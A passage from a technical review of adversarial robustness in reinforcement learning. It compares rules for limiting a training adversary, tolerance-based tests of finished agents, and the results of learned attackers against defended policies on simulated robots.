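The term r_c gives the adversary a bonus for each disturbance below maximum strength. A car that has barely begun to learn does badly under any disturbance, so the adversary gains little from strong ones and uses weak ones to collect the bonus. As the car improves, weak disturbances stop working, and the adversary gives up some of the bonus to use stronger ones.

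The car had to keep to a lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road, while the adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values. Ma and colleagues compared a baseline trained without disturbances with four adversarially trained policies. Each of the four combined the zero-sum reward or the new one with alternating training or fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Only the policy trained with the new reward and fictitious self-play was safer than the baseline, though it was slightly less efficient. It had no failures in 500 runs against an adversary trained specifically to defeat it. Most of the other three were both less safe and less efficient than the baseline.

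However, the bonus was so large that this adversary had little reason to cause a crash. The car could receive a reward of at most 3.5 per step, and the bonus was 6 per step if both disturbances stayed below their limits, so the adversary could gain at least 2.5 for every step the car stayed on the road. A crash gave it at most 11 and ended the episode. Ignoring discounting, it therefore got less total reward by causing a crash if five or more of the 200 steps remained. Ma and colleagues found this bonus the best of several they tried, but it makes the training attack needlessly weak at causing crashes, which are the most important failure.

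A smaller bonus may not keep the task solvable. Suppose the adversary at the bridge can choose a breeze with p = 10 per cent or a gale with p = 60 per cent, and gets a bonus b for the breeze. Crossing is worth 0.72 in the breeze and −0.18 in the gale. If the robot always crosses, the adversary gains 0.9 by choosing the gale, so it will do so unless b is larger than 0.9. Once it does, the robot stops crossing, the wind no longer affects the return, and the adversary goes back to the breeze to collect its bonus. With b = 0.3, at equilibrium the robot crosses a third of the time, the adversary chooses the gale 80 per cent of the time, and the robot's average return is zero.

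A bonus above 0.9 would protect the crossing, but it would also remove strong wind from the road, where the adversary gains even less from it. Schott and colleagues object that such limits don't adapt to the agent's current state. Ma and colleagues' adversary does adapt, since it picks a disturbance for each state, but in the wrong direction, because it uses strong disturbances where they do the most harm and weak ones where a disturbance does little.

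Later work on driving has moved further from the zero-sum game without limiting the attack in this way. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, reward the adversary only for collisions, because an adversary that minimises the car's total reward may only make the ride slow or uncomfortable. They instead constrain the driving agent, by penalising actions with a high collision risk and keeping its actions on perturbed readings close to its actions on clean ones. Their method raised the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent compared with existing methods. But neither constraint can restore information that the attack has removed, so a task that needs it can still become impossible.

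### Limiting how fast the environment changes

Zouitine and colleagues, who gave the example of a pendulum whose mass changes from one instant to the next, limit the speed of such changes. If ψ_t is the list of physical parameters at step t, then

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L

On the earlier two-span bridge, the wind then can't reverse between spans, so only one span is dangerous and the robot should cross.

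The speed limit doesn't restrict how far the parameters can eventually drift. Zouitine and colleagues scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L to 0.001, with episodes of 1,000 steps, so a parameter could move from one end of its range to the other within an episode. Suppose the probability of a fall starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per step. A robot that takes over 500 steps to reach the bridge arrives when the probability is above 50 per cent, too late to cross, while one that starts ten steps away faces a probability of at most about 1 per cent. The same limit can therefore make the task impossible or leave it almost free of attack, depending on how far from the bridge the robot starts.

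Zouitine and colleagues tested the speed limit on five simulated robots. They added it to M2TD3, the max-min method that searches for the worst parameter setting, and to RARL, an older method that trains an agent and an adversary against each other. The scores below are scaled so that an agent trained without an adversary scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1. The slow attack obeyed the speed limit, and the fixed test used the worst of 1,000 constant settings. None of these agents could see the parameters.

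| Training method | Slow attack | Worst fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 with speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| RARL with speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 |

The limit clearly helped both methods under slow attack, but RARL with the limit did no better there than training on randomly drawn settings, which needs no adversary. There was also a large loss on Ant, the four-legged walker, that the averages don't show. In Ant's worst fixed setting, M2TD3 with the limit scored −271, compared with 2,323 for ordinary M2TD3 and −124 for the agent trained without an adversary, so slow changes in training were not enough to prepare the walker for a constant but extreme body.

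When the parameters changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, agents trained with a limit 100 times smaller still beat the other methods on four of the five robots, even without seeing the parameters.

The theory is strongest for an agent that can see ψ. Zouitine and colleagues prove that value iteration then converges, with no need for a rectangular uncertainty set. For an agent that can't see ψ, they prove only that its worst-case return changes by a limited amount per step. If the reward function stays fixed, the bound is

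change per step ≤ L_P × γ / (1 − γ)²

Here L_P is the largest change per step in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the bound grows by 9.9 per step. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce a return above 100, so after about ten steps the bound no longer excludes anything.

### Perturbations that build up over time

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, had already introduced attacks in which each perturbation depends on the one before. They treated training as a zero-sum game in which neither side sees everything, and looked for an approximate equilibrium. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extended the idea to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must also keep a separate safety cost below a threshold. Their adversary falsifies the agent's observations. If p_t is the perturbation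 at step t, the rule is

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε_t, where ε_t = ε_{t−1} + κ‖p_{t−1}‖

The constant κ is positive. Xu and colleagues call it α, but it has nothing to do with the preservation fraction.

Unlike L, the limit ε_t can only grow. Suppose it starts at 0.01, κ is 0.1, and no perturbation may exceed 0.05 in either direction. An adversary that keeps pushing one way reaches 0.05 at the fourth step. By step 21, ε_t has passed 0.1, so it no longer restricts the adversary, which can jump from one extreme to the other in a single step. The attack is therefore weakest at the start of an episode and strongest later, regardless of where the agent is, so if the bridge comes at the end of the route, the robot faces the full attack there.

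Xu and colleagues use this rule to make the attack stronger and more realistic, and rely on the agent's training for protection. A network estimates the highest safety cost that false readings could cause, and training keeps that estimate below the threshold. At every step, the estimate assumes the agent takes the action with the highest safety cost that any permitted reading could provoke, whatever the previous perturbation was. The estimate therefore covers abrupt attacks as well as gradual ones, which makes it cautious. The printed loss function uses the action with the lowest safety cost instead, apparently by mistake. Two further constraints keep the agent's rewards hard to predict, so that an attacker can't learn their pattern.

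On four simulated tasks, the new method had the lowest safety cost under the coupled attack. When a ball had to run between two boundaries, the cost was 1.6, compared with 29.3 for the best of three other methods. The difference was small when a car had to circle a hazard, at 2.4 compared with 2.7. Most of the protection came from the cost estimate. Without it, the safety cost rose to between 17 and 28 on three tasks. Removing the reward constraints reduced the safety cost to zero on two tasks but lowered the reward on all four.

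The attack was also meant to reduce reward, but on every task the new agent earned more under attack than without one. On one task, its reward rose from 760 to 900. An attack that raises reward is far from making a task impossible, so the experiments don't test whether the rule keeps tasks solvable.

### Limiting when the adversary may strike

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, describe an older rule in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability ρ at each step. If the bridge takes k steps to cross and one wrong step is fatal, the robot survives with probability

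(1 − ρ)^k

Ignoring discounting, crossing is worthwhile only if the robot's chance of success is above one half. With ρ = 10 per cent, that chance is 53 per cent on a six-step bridge and 48 per cent on a seven-step one, so the task is no longer worth attempting with one extra step. On the road, the same interruptions only delay the robot.

A fixed number of strikes per episode would be worse for the robot, because the adversary could save every strike for the bridge.

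### One dial for the whole of training

A trainer can also adjust the attack's strength as the agent learns. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, blend the agent's action a with the adversary's action ā:

executed action = (1 − ε)a + εā

The coefficient ε starts at 0.1 and stays between 0 and 1. The method adjusts ε by comparing the current distance between the two actions with a running average of past distances. Liu and colleagues write that the attack should weaken when the actions are close together, but their formula does the opposite, raising ε when the distance falls below its average.

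The researchers tested the trained agents on four simulated robots, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction. The adaptive method did better overall than training with no adversary, a fixed ε or a randomly chosen ε. It also needs only one training run per task, whereas finding a good fixed ε takes several.

One of their checks raises doubts about whether the adaptation is responsible. A setting β controls how slowly the running average changes. At β = 1, the average stays at its starting value of zero, so the printed formula can only lower ε. Yet on Hopper, the agent earned 2,566 under an observation attack with this setting, compared with 2,621 with the best setting, and the standard deviations were about 800.

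Distance between actions is also a poor measure of danger. A small change of steering can be fatal on the bridge, while the robot can recover from a large one on the road. Even with a better measure, such as the agent's recent return, ε would be almost the same on the bridge as on the road a moment earlier. If 95 per cent of the robot's steps are on the road, an average over steps mostly reflects conditions there.

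If the robot stops crossing, a single wind-strength setting based on return can weaken the wind until crossing is worthwhile again. But to reduce the probability of a fall from 60 to 25 per cent, it has to cut the wind to 42 per cent of its full strength everywhere, including on the road, where the robot could have practised at full strength.

### Which rule spares the bridge?

With α = 0.5, the reward-preserving limit also allows a probability of 25 per cent on the bridge. Before it steps on, the robot must be able to earn at least half of 0.9, and 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.25) is 0.45. The limit leaves the wind on the road at full strength. None of the simpler rules produces this pattern by design:

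| Rule | Attack on the bridge | Attack on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for small disturbances | strong, unless the bonus is large | weak |
| Speed limit | whatever has built up on the way | weak at first, then stronger |
| Growing speed limit | strong if the bridge comes late | weak at first, then stronger |
| Fixed chance of a strike | same chance per step as on the road | same chance per step as on the bridge |
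| One dial | same strength as on the road | same strength as on the bridge |
| Preservation fraction | weaker | full strength |

The simpler rules take less computation and are less fragile. Zouitine and colleagues' speed limit added nothing to M2TD3's training time of 16 hours on one graphics card, and Liu and colleagues' method updates a single number. Schott and colleagues' method requires two extra critics, and its attack is only as reliable as those critics' estimates, whereas a speed limit or a fixed probability of attack holds however inaccurate the critics are.

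Simple rules can also have stronger convergence guarantees. Nie and colleagues limit each action perturbation δ to a fixed size ε, and estimate the agent's worst-case value by repeating

Q_adv(s, a) ← expected value of [ r + γ × min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent's policy chooses in the next state s′. They prove that alternating this update with improvements to the policy leads to the best policy for that limit. But that policy may be to stay on the bank, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task.

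Their practical algorithm avoids the difficulty in another way. The agent gathers experience without any attack, and training increases a weighted average of its two values:

ωQ + (1 − ω)Q_adv

Q is the value without an attack. The weight ω is between 0 and 1 and plays much the same role as the preservation fraction. At the unavoidable bridge, crossing has a value of 0.9 in calm weather and −0.18 in the gale, so the robot crosses if ω is above about 0.17. In the earlier example, which had weaker wind and a road round the bridge, the robot would switch routes at ω = 0.68, the same point as under the simple rule for α. The agent therefore balances nominal and worst-case value without state-by-state limits on the adversary. However, it never trains under attack, so it may have little experience of states it would reach only when attacked.

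## How can a tolerated loss of return be used to test a finished agent?

How much disturbance a finished agent can take depends heavily on which of its readings is wrong. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) trained an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and then added a constant offset to one of its eleven readings at a time. Without an offset, the agent's undiscounted total reward averaged about 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle made no real difference, with an average of 3,584, but adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity reduced the average to 415.

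The ranking also changes with the size of the error. At an offset of 0.2, an error in the robot's height did the most harm, cutting the total to 2,169, while the same error in angular velocity reduced it by about 4 per cent. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes with an offset in one direction only, so small differences mean little. But a single limit for all eleven readings would be too loose for some and needlessly tight for others.

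### Fixing the loss instead of the perturbation

The usual test fixes the size of the perturbation and measures how much return the agent loses. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies how far the strongest adversary can lower an agent's return with a budget of ε at each step. The budget is often an L∞ bound, which lets the adversary change every reading by up to ε in every state.

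The perturbation bound ε is hard to interpret on its own. Zhang and colleagues (2020) rescaled their simulated robots' readings before applying the bound, but still used 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 1.5 for a jointed arm called Reacher. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its bound to the raw readings, so each environment needs its own budget. A fixed bound makes sense when the engineer knows the largest error a sensor can make. Otherwise, it is hard to say whether withstanding ε = 0.1 is a good result.

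Chen and colleagues choose a tolerance β and look for the largest set of perturbations that reduces a given policy's return by no more than β.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, defined a controller's tolerance as the largest set of changes to the system under which the controller still meets a specification, such as keeping a car between two boundaries. They judged the full set intractable to compute, so they searched for small changes that break the specification. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) derives certified limits on perturbations, within which the expected return stays above a target.

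*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem for tasks with a finite, fully known model. It uses one number, δ, the most by which the probability of any reading may differ from the model. A larger δ gives the adversary more choices, so the worst-case return cannot rise as δ grows. The largest acceptable δ can therefore be found by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Starting from the interval between 0 and 1, this takes 24 halvings to reach the paper's precision of one ten-millionth.

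The tolerable δ depends on whether the sensor's fault is constant. In an example from Kraske and colleagues, a rover measures the size and texture of sand before deciding whether to drive across it. It can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular. If the sand is large and angular, misreading the texture as smooth sends the rover into a trap. But if the rover has already misread the size as small, misreading the texture as well makes it take the safe detour. The errors from a constant fault therefore sometimes cancel out, while an adversary that can react to the rover's earlier readings avoids this. Kraske and colleagues prove that the tolerable δ is never larger against a reactive adversary than against a constant fault. The δ for a reactive adversary is also faster to compute, taking polynomial rather than exponential time in the worst case.

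Their method handled tasks with tens of thousands of states and is sound if the worst-case returns are exact. Chen and colleagues give up that guarantee to handle neural-network policies, continuous readings and unknown dynamics.

### From total loss to a budget for each reading

Chen and colleagues give each reading i in each state s its own budget r_i(s), which is the most an adversary may shift that reading in either direction. They look for the budgets with the largest sum, averaged over the states the agent visits, such that no adversary staying within them can lower the agent's expected return by more than β.

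To connect a local budget with the total loss, they use a known identity about two policies. An agent that acts on false readings behaves like an undisturbed agent with a different policy, so the identity gives

loss = −[ 1 / (1 − γ) ] × average of A(s, a)

The advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value of the actions the undisturbed policy would take in that state. The formula averages the advantage over the states and actions that occur under attack. For example, if false readings make a robot arm choose actions worth 0.2 less than its usual ones, and γ = 0.99, its total loss is 0.2 / 0.01, or 20.

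The difficulty is that nobody knows which states the agent will visit under an attack that hasn't yet been chosen. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the same obstacle in training, where the identity needs data from a policy that the algorithm has yet to learn. Chen and colleagues therefore average over the states of undisturbed runs and add a penalty. For every adversary within the budgets, they require

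average over undisturbed states of [ immediate loss + w × divergence ] ≤ (1 − γ)β

The immediate loss is the negative of the average advantage of the actions the agent takes on the false reading. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the false reading changes the agent's action probabilities. The penalty weight w is a positive constant. Chen and colleagues write it as α, but it is unrelated to the preservation fraction.

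The bridge example shows why the penalty is needed. A robot that walks down the middle when it isn't under attack never visits the edge, so its undisturbed runs don't show how dangerous a wrong step there would be. If the adversary's false readings barely change the robot's actions, it stays near the middle and the undisturbed runs remain a fair guide. The penalty uses up part of the tolerance whenever the actions change, which leaves smaller budgets.

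The requirement still covers every possible adversary, so Chen and colleagues approximate it near the true reading. The cost of giving reading i a budget r_i becomes

|g_i| r_i + ½ M_i r_i²

Here g_i is the rate at which the immediate loss changes as the reading starts to move, and M_i describes how that rate grows. M_i also includes the penalty and an allowance for errors in several readings that make each other worse. Both numbers depend on how strongly the policy reacts to the reading, so a reading that the policy ignores gets a large budget. The best budgets are then

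r_i(s) = [ κ − |g_i(s)| ] / M_i(s)

The number κ is the same for all states and readings. It comes from undisturbed runs and rises with β.

Suppose an agent has two readings and a single state, with g = 0 for both, M = 1 for the first and M = 4 for the second. With β = 20 and γ = 0.99, the total loss at that state can be at most 0.2. The formula gives κ = 0.57 and budgets of 0.57 and 0.14, which account for losses of 0.16 and 0.04. The second reading gets a quarter of the first's budget because it is four times as sensitive.

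At each step of a test, the program computes these budgets from the true state. An attacker then picks a false reading within the budgets, and the agent acts on it.

The formula assumes that every budget lies between zero and a maximum, and it can go wrong when one doesn't. Suppose both readings have M = 1, but g is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The formula then gives κ = 0.84 and budgets of 0.84 and −0.16. A negative budget makes no sense, so Chen and colleagues raise any budget below 0.001 to 0.001. But κ was calculated as if the negative budget offset part of the loss from the first, and the first budget stays at 0.84 after the second is raised. The first budget alone produces a loss of 0.35, well above the permitted 0.2.

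The method also needs estimates of the advantage, which Chen and colleagues get from an extra network trained alongside the policy. Someone testing an agent from another source would have to train that network afterwards. Doing so is probably feasible, since Zhang and colleagues trained a new critic for finished policies to attack them.

### A bound too loose to use

Chen and colleagues prove that if the penalised requirement holds, the loss can't exceed the tolerance by more than

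γ²G² / [ 2w(1 − γ)³ ]

where G is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. The proof limits the shift in visited states with a result from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 490,000 × G²/w. The ordinary Hopper agent had a w of 0.15, so even if no advantage were larger than 1, the bound would allow a loss of over 3 million above the tolerance. That agent's entire discounted return is 269. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the advantage network or in the approximation near the true reading.

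An earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues on how much return a fixed policy can lose to observation attacks is similarly loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it guarantees a loss below 40 only if false readings change the agent's action probabilities by no more than about 0.002 in total variation distance. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the tolerance holds in practice.

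### How close did the losses come to the tolerance?

Chen and colleagues tested agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four training runs for each combination of robot and algorithm. The four algorithms were:

- PPO, a standard method with no special protection against false readings
- SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, which penalises a policy if small changes in its readings can greatly change its actions
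- ATLA-PPO, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which trains the agent and a learned adversary in turn
- WocaR-PPO, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which takes the worst case into account without running attacks.

Four attackers then chose false readings within the budgets. One chose at random, one looked for readings with a low estimated value, and one looked for readings that changed the agent's action most. The fourth, Sun and colleagues' PA-AD, learns by trial and error which changes of action do the most harm over time.

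The tolerances were 5, 10, 20 and 40. Undisturbed discounted returns ranged from 256 to 422, so the highest tolerance was about 9 to 16 per cent of the return. The table gives the largest loss any attacker caused at tolerances of 20 and 40.

| Training | Hopper, β = 20 | Hopper, β = 40 | HalfCheetah, β = 20 | HalfCheetah, β = 40 | Walker2d, β = 20 | Walker2d, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
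| PPO | 2.7 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 34.2 | 60.5 | 105.6 |
| SA-PPO | 14.6 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 22.4 | 15.4 | 128.3 |
| ATLA-PPO | 24.5 | 127.7 | 13.4 | 26.1 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| WocaR-PPO | 9.3 | 21.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

The largest loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of the 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and tolerance. It exceeded the tolerance by more than a quarter in seven of them, five on Walker2d. In the three worst failures at β = 40, the agent lost between 2.6 and 3.2 times the permitted amount.

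The tolerance is more useful as a rough upper limit on the loss than as a prediction of it. The largest loss was within 25% of the tolerance in only 13 of the 48 cases, and it was less than half the tolerance in 17. In those 17 cases, the perturbation set may have been smaller than necessary, or the attackers may have missed the worst perturbation in it. Random noise never caused a loss above the tolerance, while PA-AD caused six of the seven large failures. On Walker2d with β = 40, the PPO agent lost at most 23 to the other three attackers and 106 to PA-AD, so a stronger attacker could well turn some of the 37 successes into failures.

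The smallest tolerances are also hard to check. The PPO agent on HalfCheetah had an average return of 421.5 with a standard deviation of 57.5. Its largest loss was 12.3 at β = 5 but only 3.9 at β = 10, where the budgets were larger.

Losses varied much more with a fixed perturbation size than with a fixed tolerated loss. On HalfCheetah, a perturbation size of ε = 0.2 reduced the PPO agent's return by 399, almost all of it, and the SA-PPO agent's by 12. With a tolerated loss of β = 40, the same agents lost 34 and 22.

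An engineer could also adjust ε for each agent until the measured loss reached the tolerance. For a loss of 40 on HalfCheetah, the PPO agent would need an ε below 0.05 and the SA-PPO agent one above 0.2. The engineer would have to attack the agent again at each candidate ε, but wouldn't need an advantage network or penalty weight. Chen and colleagues compare their budgets only with fixed values of ε. Their results show that β is easier to interpret than ε, but not that separate budgets control the loss better than one well-chosen ε.

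### Choosing the penalty weight

Without the penalty, the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 24 cases that Chen and colleagues tested, and at β = 20 it ranged from 55 to 285.

They chose the weight w separately for each robot and algorithm from measurements of undisturbed runs, and the values ranged from 0.0075 to 0.25. The result can change abruptly with w. On Hopper with β = 40, the WocaR-PPO agent lost 189 at w = 0.15 and 22 at w = 0.2. The ATLA-PPO agent lost 128 at the selected weight of 0.0075 but only 18 at 0.02, so a better weight would have prevented that failure.

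Chen and colleagues warn that the formula becomes unreliable when many budgets reach their maximum, but a weight can fail even when few do. Only 0.3 per cent of budgets were at the maximum in the failed ATLA-PPO test, compared with 7.5 per cent in the SA-PPO test, where the loss stayed within the tolerance. An engineer would therefore still have to run strong attacks to check whether the chosen weight works.

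The weight w also complicates comparisons between agents. A fixed-size test ranks agents by how much return they lose. If every agent loses roughly β, the ranking has to use the size of the budgets instead. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent had the largest budgets for nearly all readings, but budgets depend on w as well as on the agent, and w differed between agents.

### Losses late in an episode

An agent can fail its task and still lose little discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps into an episode counts for about 5 per cent of its undiscounted value. Suppose a Hopper agent earns the same reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode. If it falls after 300 steps, it loses 70 per cent of its total reward but only 5 per cent of its discounted return. For an agent with a discounted return of 269, that is a loss of 13, which is within a tolerance of 20.

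In the experiments on Hopper with β = 40, PA-AD reduced the WocaR-PPO agent's discounted return by 8 per cent, which was within the tolerance, but halved its total reward from 3,358 to 1,663. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using the average reward per step instead. Moving γ closer to 1 would also give later rewards more weight, but it would loosen the theoretical bound further, making it about a thousand times larger at γ = 0.999.

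### What a fixed policy loses and what an adapted one could earn

Chen and colleagues limit how much return a fixed policy loses, while the preservation fraction concerns the return that an adapted policy could achieve. For example, the offset in the torso's angular velocity reduced the finished Hopper agent's reward by 88 per cent, but it is reward-preserving at every α because an adapted agent could subtract it. The fixed policy's loss is more useful for a test, because a finished agent won't learn to make the correction.

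Limiting this loss to β also sets a lower bound on the achievable return. The best policy adapted to a given attack does at least as well against it as the unadapted policy, so the achievable return at the start of an episode is at least the agent's undisturbed return minus β. Suppose an optimal agent has a nominal return of 100, the worst case is 20, and β is 20. An attack within the tolerance then leaves an achievable return of at least 80, which preserves at least 75 per cent of the gap between the worst-case and nominal returns.

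But like FARR's floor, this guarantee applies to the average over whole episodes, not to every state. If a robot reaches a certain bridge in only one episode out of 50, an attack that lowers its return by 100 there lowers its average return by just 2. Schott and colleagues' definition protects a share of the gap at that bridge however rarely the robot reaches it. Chen and colleagues' formula would probably still set small budgets on the bridge, because a wrong action there has a large negative advantage, but their limit on the total loss doesn't require them.

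Chen and colleagues have used their budgets only for testing, and they warn that estimates made early in training may be unreliable. The budgets may also be a poor limit for a training adversary for a more basic reason. They are smallest where the current policy is most easily misled, so the agent would get little practice with the errors it handles worst. On Hopper, for example, the adversary could barely change the angular velocity, although the agent could learn to correct a constant error in it. Schott and colleagues' practical method has a similar weakness, because its reference policy hasn't learned the correction either.

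## Does training against a limited attacker protect against one that does not hold back?

The reward-preserving limit applies only to the adversary used in training. An attacker who wants a robot to fall off a bridge has no reason to leave it a safe way across, so a deployed agent may face much worse attacks than any it encountered in training.

The reply to this objection is that the limit is there to help the agent learn. An agent learns nothing from a task that no policy could complete, so it may learn more from an adversary that holds back. Testing whether it has learned enough requires attacking the trained agent without the limit. The test attacker still needs a bound on magnitude, since readings are useless if an attacker can replace them with anything, but within that bound it should be free to make the most damaging changes it can. Schott and colleagues partly follow this rule. Their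 test attacks ignore α and use a constant magnitude at every step, but compute each false reading with a single, fairly simple calculation.

### What can theory promise?

For dynamics attacks in a small, fully known environment, robust value iteration finds the policy with the best worst-case return. This is the α = 0 case, and the guarantee does not hold for any higher α. In the example with two routes, an agent trained at α = 0.8 takes the risky route.

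The rule for when an agent switches actions limits how much worst-case return it can lose through a single choice. If every action is exactly at its threshold, an agent that passes over a safer action gives up at most α/(1 − α) times as much in the worst case as it gains in calm conditions. But this bound covers only one choice, and it assumes that the agent will respond perfectly to the worst-case attack afterwards, which training at a higher α doesn't teach it to do.

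With neural networks, even training at α = 0 does not guarantee protection, because the networks may not find the best policy and Schott and colleagues' adversary mostly draws magnitudes far below its limit. Only experiments can show how well a trained agent withstands a determined attacker, and if they are wrong, they overestimate its robustness. An attack that cuts an agent's return to 2,000 shows that the worst case is 2,000 or lower, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

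### Why is a single gradient step a weak test?

An attacker that takes one gradient step per reading looks for the false reading that does the most immediate harm, without planning ahead. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic and prove that several common types can miss the strongest attack.

For example, when the robot is on the near bank, an attacker who relies on its calm-weather Q-values will send it along the road, because that action has the lowest value, and the robot will arrive late but safe. An attacker who plans ahead will encourage it to step onto the bridge, even though that action has the highest value, and then misreport its position until it walks off the edge, for a return of −0.9.

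Schott and colleagues' main attack uses a critic's estimates of future return, but those estimates reflect the conditions in which the agent trained and don't account for what the attacker could do at the next step. The agent also trained against the same kind of attack it faces in the test.

Sun and colleagues found that an attacker that plans can do more damage with the same perturbation budget. In the Atari game RoadRunner, an agent scored 46,278 without an attack, 17,012 under a gradient attack that made its best action less likely, and zero under an attacker that had learned to plan.

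### Attackers that learn

Such an attacker is a reinforcement learning agent that observes the true state and receives the negative of the victim's reward. Over many episodes, it can learn to settle for a small loss to the victim now to set up a larger one later.

In SA-RL (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker learns to produce the false reading directly. This works for robots with a dozen or so readings but is hard when the observation is an image. In RoadRunner, SA-RL barely lowered the victim's score. In Sun and colleagues' PA-AD, the attacker learns only which way to push the victim's action, and a separate calculation finds a false reading that does so. This usually leaves much less to learn, because most agents have far fewer actions than readings, but the attacker needs access to the victim's network.

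In principle, the best solution to either learning problem is the strongest possible attack within the budget, but neither method always finds it. Against unprotected agents, SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the total reward to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. PA-AD was stronger on Ant, which has 111 readings, where it reduced the total reward to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL.

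Learned attackers can also defeat agents that look well defended. On Ant, an agent trained with SA-PPO earned a return of 4,292 without an attack. An attack that changed its action as much as possible at each step did not lower its return, which averaged 4,662. The learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD lowered it to 2,511 and −1,296, respectively.

### How did defended agents fare in 2026?

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate, and a badly tuned attacker makes its victim look robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six defences and ran 432 versions of PA-AD against each. The settings of the strongest 5 per cent of attackers overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned against one agent is a poor test of another.

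They therefore used 2,328 attackers per defence on each robot, compared with between 30 and about 200 in earlier studies. The attackers included PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust SARSA, which learns a critic for the victim and looks for readings that lead to low-valued actions. The table gives each defence's average total reward without an attack and under the most damaging attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
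|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Radial trains the agent on a pessimistic estimate of how an attack could change its action probabilities. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes recorded without an attack. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA-PPO that trains against PA-AD instead of SA-RL.

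Performance without an attack was a poor guide to robustness. WocaR-PPO had the highest return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d without an attack, but the lowest on both under attack. On Hopper, Advis went from the lowest return without an attack to the highest under attack.

The two methods that train against a learned attacker are the most relevant to the objection to reward-preserving training, because their attackers are not required to leave any return achievable. On HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO's return still fell to 343 under a newly trained SA-RL attacker, the same kind used in its training. SA-PPO and Radial, which never train against an attacker, kept more than ten times as much. Training against an attacker without that requirement therefore doesn't guarantee protection either. However, every method had the same 2 million training steps, and methods that also train an attacker may need more.

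The ranking of defences has also changed since 2021. In Sun and colleagues' tests, PA-ATLA had the highest reward under its worst attack on all four robots. In Andam and colleagues' 2026 tests, it still beat SA-PPO on Walker2d but did worse on HalfCheetah and Hopper. This may be partly because earlier studies often added SA-PPO's penalty to other defences, whereas Andam and colleagues tested each defence alone.

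*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) supports this explanation. With the same number and types of attackers, adding the penalty raised WocaR-PPO's worst result from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. Across the two studies, a different method came first on each robot.

The second study also trained agents to keep their estimated loss under attack below a chosen share of their return. These agents were among the most robust, but they lost more than the chosen limit in five of six cases. On Walker2d, an agent trained with a limit of 10 per cent lost 33 per cent of its reward. The comparison is rough, because the limit applied to an estimate of discounted return and the tests measured total reward, but it shows that limiting loss in training doesn't guarantee the same limit under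 a real attack.

The ranking of methods also depends on which attackers the average includes. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-PPO against the strongest 2 per cent of attackers, but SA-PPO did better when the average included more of the weaker ones. The results varied a lot between runs, and Andam and colleagues chose which agents to report partly by their results against these same attackers, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

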